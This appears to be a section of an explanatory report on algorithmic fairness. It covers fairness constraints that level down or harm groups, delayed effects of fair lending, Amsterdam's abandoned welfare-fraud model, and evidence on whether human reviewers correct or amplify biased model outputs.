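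Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. They also cite tests of image-recognition models in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering every group's average true positive rate.

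Their remedy is the third row of the table, which they call a minimum rate constraint. For cancer screening it would be

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ m, for every group g

where m is the lowest acceptable true positive rate, here 80%. Lowering the rate for white patients no longer does anything to satisfy the constraint. When the researchers applied a minimum selection rate to census income data, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and only then did both rise together. A less demanding minimum gave women the same selection rate as ordinary demographic parity without reducing the rate for men. It was also more accurate than parity, though a gap between the sexes remained.

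Reaching full equality this way usually reduces accuracy more, and somebody has to pay for the extra scans. The remedy is also harder to apply when places are limited, because a job or an inspection given to one person is not available to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses needed to help the worse-off group but object to losses that help nobody.

They also discuss levelling down outside computing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. But when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the legality of same-sex marriage was in dispute, supporters of same-sex couples welcomed this as a temporary protest. Levelling down can therefore serve a purpose, but not when a training algorithm does it to avoid a few errors.

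### When equal rates work against patients

Unlike levelling down, which leaves the disadvantaged group where it was, some fairness constraints can make that group worse off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows that common fairness rules can deny useful medical tests to the minority patients they are supposed to protect.

Their example is screening for type 2 diabetes, which on average benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated risk from age, body mass index and, in one version, race and ethnicity, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. The version without race underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of white patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening, although about 2% of Asian patients with that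 estimate have diabetes. A clinic using this version would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

Adding race to the model corrects these errors, but a fairness constraint can reintroduce similar errors. A clinic that used accurate scores and a single cut-off of 1.5% would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

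| Rule | Cut-off for white patients | Cut-off for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Either constraint would deny screening to Asian patients with a 2% risk and would screen white patients with a 1.2% risk, who are better off without it.

A single cut-off produces different false negative rates in the two groups because their risks are spread differently. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the first, 500 people have a 1% risk and 500 have a 10% risk. In the second, 100 people have a 1% risk and 900 have a 10% risk. A cut-off of 1.5% misses five of the 55 cases in the first group, or 9%, but only one of the 91 cases in the second, or 1%. The rates differ even though the risk estimates are correct and the clinic applies the same cut-off to everybody, because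 more people in the first group fall below it.

To find out whether a court or clinic holds two groups to the same standard, one has to compare the people at the margin, who only just qualified. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, which Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. If one group has a higher false positive rate, this may result from harsher treatment or from a higher base rate, and the error rate alone cannot show which.

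They also give an example from criminal justice. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who used the same cut-off for both sexes would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

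The critique is most convincing for diabetes. The number of people who can be screened is not fixed, and most of the consequences of screening, good and bad, fall on the patient. The label comes from blood tests given in the survey, so it does not depend on who sees a doctor. When Chohlas-Wood's team used doctors' diagnoses as the label instead, the model underestimated risk for everyone, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was an input. The percentages count patients but don't measure how much each one loses, and a patient whose risk is close to 1.5% has little to gain from screening or from avoiding it. Some people would accept these losses because they think it is wrong to base medical decisions on race, or fear that doing so encourages belief in innate racial differences.

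When resources are limited, a constraint may be a reasonable choice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and be arrested. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produced 710. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the most efficient plan, and the most popular choice was to match the population, which was half Black. Many people would think an equal split worth 20 fewer appearances.

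### When more loans lower a group's credit scores

The diabetes example considers only the immediate decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a group afterwards. They model a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay a loan and fall when they default. The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

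where π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average effect of a loan on their scores. The researchers assume that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so if ρ(x) is the probability of repayment,

Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x))

A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that chance to be above 80% to expect a profit. Between these two figures, a loan helps the borrower but not the bank, so a constraint that makes the bank lend more can benefit the group. Below two thirds, the extra loans hurt both the borrowers and the bank.

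For example, suppose group A has 1,000 people.

| Chance of repaying | People in group A | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 200 | +7.5 |
| 30% | 600 | −82.5 |

Group B is nine times as large as group A, and 60% of its members have a 90% chance of repaying. The rest have a 30% chance. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Under demographic parity, it lends to 60% of both, because lending less to group B would cost it more than the extra defaults in group A.

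| Share of group A that gets a loan | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% (demographic parity) | −4.5 |

A moderate increase in lending helps group A, but demographic parity leaves it worse off than before the bank made any loans. A minimum selection rate of 60% would also leave the group worse off, so levelling up is safe only when the decision benefits the people who receive it.

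Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt's team had used. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as no constraint. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. The researchers also prove that neither is always safer, since equal opportunity does harm in some populations where demographic parity does not.

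These results show what could happen under assumed gains and penalties, not what happened to real borrowers. The model also treats a refusal as harmless, although someone refused a loan may lose a chance to buy a house or start a business. Constraints look better if the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, because without them it would lend that group too little.

A bank that could predict these effects would not need demographic parity. Liu's team suggest choosing the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping the bank's loss of profit within a limit. In the example, that rate would be 40% if the limit allowed it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a fairness constraint that a model meets only if its estimated long-term effect is acceptable. Both approaches need good estimates of how decisions affect people,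 which most lenders and agencies lack.

Because applicants also change over time, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that a model's fairness must be maintained continuously rather than achieved once.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model carefully before using it, but it still behaved differently in use than in testing. The Dutch government already had a bad reputation for biased algorithms that had harmed innocent people, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*. The newspaper investigated the project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, which published its account as *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

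The model, Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, explains that the model used 15 inputs, none of which directly recorded a protected attribute. Its labels came from past investigations, which the city admitted involved subjective judgement.

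The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looked biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, and against non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

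The city reweighted the training data by nationality, and in tests on applications from 2021 and 2022 the difference almost disappeared. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

The live pilot in mid-2023 went less well. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, and about the same share found a problem as under the old process. In November 2023 the city announced it was ending the project.

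Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was probably too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled as needing investigation, but the old process had flagged only about 7% of the people it covered. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighing had corrected for one group of past applicants, and new applicants may have differed from them in unmeasured ways. Chance may also have played a part, since the pilot lasted only a few months. The precise figures are uncertain because the city ran the tests itself, for privacy reasons, and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

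Even before the pilot, the reweighing widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so reducing bias on one definition does not always increase it on another. Lighthouse Reports says that it does and regards the side effects of the reweighing as mathematically inevitable, but the impossibility theorems do not prove this.

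### Can a fair model protect an unfair system?

A broader objection is that a fairness constraint can make a harmful system look acceptable. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Equalising wrongful flags changes who goes through this but may not reduce how many people do. The city could have met its criterion by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants.

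Guo and Geiger report that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought Smart Check threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that fairness tools may be slowing real solutions, such as better access to healthcare. Extra safeguards may not satisfy the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

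Defenders of constraints reply that the alternatives may be worse. Amsterdam's first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, and the caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

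This is a good reason not to use the same model without a constraint, but a weaker reason to use a model at all, because a city can also investigate fewer people or change the rules that lead to mistakes on application forms. The pilot also did not show whether the constrained model was fairer than the caseworkers at the time, because the model had replaced them completely, leaving nothing to compare it with.

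The Amsterdam case is evidence that fairness work does not always protect the system it examines. The city stated in advance what the model should achieve, measured wrongful flags by group in live use, and dropped the model when it fell short.

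## Do human reviewers correct unfair outputs?

Human reviewers have narrowed gaps between groups in some settings, but in others they have passed on the model's bias or added their own. Many organisations have a person check a model's outputs because a model that met its fairness constraint in testing can still treat groups unequally in use, as Amsterdam's did. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

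### What a reviewer has to do

To correct unfair outputs, a reviewer must notice that something is wrong, know what the right decision would be, and override the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Reviewers have trouble noticing unfair outputs because unfairness is usually a pattern across many decisions. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refuses one in five good borrowers in group A, but a loan officer who reads one file at a time sees only an applicant with a poor score.

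It may also be unclear which outputs are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people who oversee an AI system in the European Union are supposed to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and asks whether they must follow the developer's interpretation of fairness. A reviewer who defines fairness as demographic parity would change different decisions from one who defines it as calibration.

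Reviewers can also rely on the model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

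The rate at which reviewers override a model is a poor measure of whether they make its outputs fairer. The lender's model refuses 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and one in five refusals in each group is a mistake. If a reviewer overturns 70 of these 700 refusals, the override rate is 10%.

| Refusals overturned | Good borrowers refused, group A | Good borrowers refused, group B | Gap | Correct overrides |
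|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 15 points | – |
| 50 in A and 20 in B, chosen at random | 18% | 4.5% | 13.5 points | 14 of 70 |
| 50 in A and 20 in B, all mistakes | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 points | 70 of 70 |
| 30 in A chosen at random, and all 40 mistakes in B | 18.8% | 0% | 18.8 points | 46 of 70 |

The reviewer who widens the gap gets most overrides right, but judges group B's files perfectly and group A's no better than chance. The reviewer who picks at random narrows the gap slightly, but only by giving loans to 56 people who will default.

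### Screeners who caught a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether reviewers notice a model's mistakes. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score most reports from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

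For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so the tool showed some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers' choices were sound.

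The workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

This is good evidence against complete automation bias, but the workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because workers could see in a family's file the history that the tool had missed. They cannot tell from one file whether the tool's label is biased. The racial gap in investigations changed little after the county introduced the tool.

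In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a second group of researchers examined what would have happened without the workers. The county then sent them corrected data, so they reran every calculation and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of reported children whom the county investigated and the share it would have investigated by following the tool's high-risk scores alone.

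| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which by itself can widen the absolute gap between them. But the relative gap would also have been wider, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% under the workers' decisions.

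The workers therefore kept the tool from widening the racial gap. The gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so there is little sign that workers did better with it than without it. It is also unclear whether the workers made the decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers with the tool for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy, and note that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcome as the tool. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes supporting evidence from other research in Allegheny, where screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the risk that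 the tool predicted.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny figures cover 2015 to 2018, and comparing one period with another cannot rule out the effects of other changes. A later trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*, avoids this problem by assigning families at random. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see risk scores for only some families.

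The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It summarised the family's history and did not use race or the current allegation. Teams did not have to look at it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose scores were visible to the teams went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in a broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, is statistically significant. The teams achieved these reductions without investigating more families.

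When teams could not see the risk score, their investigation rate was about 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Among children with below-median scores, the difference was 60 points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

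The law did not allow the researchers to test the tool without the teams, so they simulated its decisions by selecting the 30% of children with the highest scores. This rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than teams did without the score. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller for teams with the score than under the simulated rule, although some of these differences are imprecisely estimated.

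The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as before, but chose different children within each range of scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score changed what the teams discussed. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about four points more likely to mention the urgency of a report or how it compared with the family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

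### Recruiters at Jobindex

The most recent field evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them 100 candidates for each job before they search, and they can use or skip these recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

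They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For the recommender alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact the recommender's top candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter actually contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
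| Recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – candidates from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – candidates from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.876 |

The comparison between recruiters who used the recommendations and those who skipped them is weak because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult a job seemed and its industry. The recommender's choices were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used it, at 0.710, than for all jobs, which suggests that the two sets of jobs differed from the start. The article reports an improvement of 0.063 from combining recruiters and recommender, but the averages in the table imply 0.041. The larger figure matches a different comparison, so it is unclear whether the improvement is statistically significant.

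A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the recommender's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters chose to contact from the list, so the recruiters corrected part of the imbalance.

How they did so is unclear, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted varied shortlists, perhaps without realising it. They would have had to infer gender from the rest of the CV, which people can often do. The recruiters may instead have judged the CVs on their merits, while the recommender reproduced choices from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, review may have worked partly because Jobindex hid gender from the reviewers.

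The ratio compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If more of the vacancies were in trades with few women, the ratio would be below 1 even if recruiters were unbiased. But men were also overrepresented within 85% of the 87 job categories. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign that balance made matches less suitable.

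### When people pass on a model's bias

Wilson and her co-authors tested whether people would resist recommendations that favoured one race. They recruited 528 Americans online, who chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, in a total of 1,526 rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the experiment's purpose. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated race.

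A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured each group about equally often. The researchers then showed them simulated AI recommendations with two levels of bias. The moderate level copied the preferences of real language models, which favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the comparison group. At the severe level, the AI recommended candidates from only one group.

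Participants' choices closely followed the AI's recommendations at both levels of bias, whichever group it favoured. With severe bias, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The results look worse than that, because few people chose differently even when the list was completely one-sided.

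Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect ideas such as race and status. They were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and job status. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no clear difference.

The experiment probably overstates how much bias experienced recruiters would accept. The candidates were equally qualified, so no recommendation was wrong on its merits, and following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. But employers often choose between similar candidates, and a small, consistent preference in those cases can produce a large gap in hiring between groups.

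### Professionals who followed neither the fair model nor the biased one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found much weaker reliance on AI. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid more.

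About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" model that used neither trait. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the AI. They followed both models equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

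Without AI, participants slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Their own stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model or no model.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the generic model did change whom participants favoured, so it influenced them even though they followed it only loosely. Their decisions were probably less biased against women than the model's own would have been. As with the reviewer in the lending example who overturned refusals at random, ignoring much of a model's advice reduces the effect of its bias but also loses much of its accuracy.

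The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

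### Judges who override selectively

In the courts, human reviewers have widened a racial gap by responding differently to the same risk scores. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and her co-authors, found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. Albright found that this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

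Differences between counties can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a score recommends release for 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants in two counties.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Judges follow the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 800 | 200 | 90% of the time |
| County 2 | 200 | 800 | 60% of the time |
| Released | 840 | 660 | |

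All these defendants have a low score, and within each county Black and white defendants have the same chance of release. But overall, 84% of the white defendants are released, compared with 66% of the Black defendants. If judges also override the recommendation more often for Black defendants, the gap grows.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's research on judges also linked uneven use of risk scores to larger differences between Black and white defendants. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who received risk scores still predicted less accurately than the scores alone, and used them in ways that increased racial disparities. All of this work first appeared by 2019. The newer and more encouraging field results come from child protection and recruitment, so they do not show that judges now use scores more evenly.

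### Why hiding group membership can backfire

A prediction that ignores group membership leads to more equal decisions if the organisation acts on it automatically. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that it may not do so if the prediction goes to a person who has mistaken beliefs about the groups.

In the model, an evaluator wants to estimate people's performance as accurately as possible. The evaluator starts with a belief about each group's average and revises it after seeing a machine's prediction, giving the prediction more weight if the machine draws on more data. The machine predicts either one average for both groups combined or a separate average for each.

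For example, suppose women average 62 on a test and men average 60, but an evaluator believes that women average 55 and men 65. A machine that ignores sex reports a combined average of 61. The evaluator expected 60, so he raises both estimates by about a point, to 55.9 for women and 65.9 for men. He can learn from the combined average that people do slightly better than he thought, but not how women's and men's scores differ.

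If the machine reports separate averages, the gap between the evaluator's two estimates is on average

(σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) / (σ² + ½nτ²)

where δ is the gap he believed in, Δ is the true gap, σ measures how much individual scores vary, τ measures how unsure he is about each group's average, and n is the number of past scores that the machine uses. If σ is 10, τ is 5 and n is 72, the true gap gets 90% of the weight and his old belief gets 10%. He now estimates 61.3 for women and 60.5 for men.

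| Women's estimate minus men's | Machine ignores sex | Machine uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | +2 |
| Evaluator with the machine | −10 | +0.8 |

Ignoring sex makes the machine's own estimates equal, but leaves the evaluator's bias untouched. Reporting the averages separately almost removes it.

The result depends on the evaluator being wrong in this way. If he correctly believed that two groups were equal, separate averages could only add chance differences. They would create a gap of about nine points in his estimates if he believed the groups were equal when they really differed by ten. The result also depends on him wanting to be accurate, because information about women's scores will not change the decisions of someone who simply prefers to hire men.

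Gillis and her co-authors tested the idea in an experiment. Participants estimated people's scores on a mathematics test using each person's age, sex and education and the average score of similar people. Some participants saw an average for men and women together, and others saw an average for the person's own sex.

Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who saw combined averages nevertheless gave women lower estimates overall, while those who saw separate averages gave women and men about the same estimates. The reason differed slightly from the one in the model. Participants misjudged how education and age related to women's scores compared with men's, although they did not generally rate a woman below a man of the same age and education. The separate averages corrected this misjudgment. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

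An employer using this finding would face the legal difficulty described earlier, because the prediction would depend openly on sex. The finding also suggests one possible reason the fair model in the Joint Research Centre experiment did not reduce nationality bias. The model gave participants no information about how Italians and Germans had actually performed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model did remove the preference for women.

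### What separates success from failure

The studies differ most clearly in whether reviewers had information that the model lacked. Screeners in Allegheny and Colorado had the current allegation, which their tools' scores left out. The Colorado agency had deliberately kept the tool's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own judgement was needed. Participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used, so their overrides could reflect their preferences or a different reading of those facts, but not new evidence. Grimon and Mills cite other research which found that people and algorithms work best together when people have more expertise in the task and know where their advantage lies.

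Extra information is not enough to make overrides fairer. Judges have far more information about a defendant than a risk score uses, yet their overrides widened the racial gap in Kentucky. One difference is that the Colorado teams had to agree on every decision, so one person's prejudice or habit had less influence. Larger teams also achieved larger reductions in some disparities, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random, and nobody compared teams with individuals.

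Time may also affect whether reviewers correct unfair outputs. De-Arteaga's team cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased automation bias, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. Participants in the Washington experiment had less than a minute for each CV and answered to nobody. When recruiters at Jobindex used the recommendations, the ratio of women to men became more equal as they looked more closely, rising from 0.734 for the CVs they saw in search results to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that careful thought leads to fairer choices, though the recruiters may also have opened the CVs of women who were especially well qualified.

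The form of the advice also differed. The Colorado teams received a score describing a family's history and had to decide what to do about it, while the Washington participants received the names of the people to choose. Reviewers can weigh a score alongside other evidence, but they tend to simply accept or reject a recommendation. None of these studies gave the same reviewers both forms of advice, so the setting may explain the difference instead.

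## How can review be arranged so that it corrects more?

An organisation can have people decide each case with the model's help, handle exceptions and appeals, or oversee the aggregate results. People see a different kind of unfairness in each role.

| What people do | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decide each case | Wrong or missing facts in a file | Differences between groups |
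| Handle exceptions and appeals | Mistakes that somebody has noticed | Mistakes that nobody reports |
| Supervise totals | Gaps in approval, error and override rates | Why a particular person was refused |

Reading more files may not help a case reviewer see a group disparity. In the original lending example, one in five refusals in each group is a mistake. A loan officer who checks 50 refusals from each group will find about ten mistakes in each and may conclude that the model treats the groups alike. But the lender wrongly refuses 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 5% in group B. To see this, the officer would also need to know how many good borrowers the lender approved in each group.

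Appeals correct errors only for the people who file them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) points out that people must ask for a review after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers in group A and 5% in group B. If 10% of those refused in group A appeal and 50% of those in group B do, and every appeal succeeds, the shares fall to 18% and 2.5%. The gap between the groups grows from 15 to 15.5 percentage points, even though every correction is right.

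Supervisors can compare approval rates immediately. Error rates are harder to measure, because a refused applicant never has the chance to repay. Supervisors can respond to a gap by changing the model or its cut-off, which a case reviewer usually cannot do.

### Which cases should go to a person?

A team with 1,000 hours to review 10,000 applications can spend six minutes on each, or half an hour on each of 2,000. A common way to choose the 2,000 is selective prediction, in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to reviewers.

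Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this rule in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. Passing on more cases raised average accuracy on the remaining ones in all five datasets, but the groups the models already predicted well gained most. In one dataset, passing on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-predicted group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In another, accuracy fell for the worst-predicted group.

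Accuracy can fall because a model may be confident and wrong. One of the tasks was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid and miss untreated patients. Suppose it reads X-rays from 100 untreated patients and gets 60 right. It is confident about 60 of the 100, but only 30 of those answers are right. If it refers the other 40 cases to a doctor, its accuracy on the cases it keeps falls from 60% to 50%, and no doctor reviews the 30 cases it confidently got wrong.

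The groups in these experiments combined a trait with the correct answer, such as patients with fluid but no tube, so they were narrower than the groups that discrimination law usually protects. Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank substantially when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before passing on any cases, but that training requires group records. A later benchmark, *FairlyUncertain* (2024), also found that passing on uncertain cases reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between groups.

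Confidence rules can also send some groups to review more often than others. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that they send the smallest subgroups most often. This may help people in those subgroups if reviewers are good, but it may mean longer waits and more questions.

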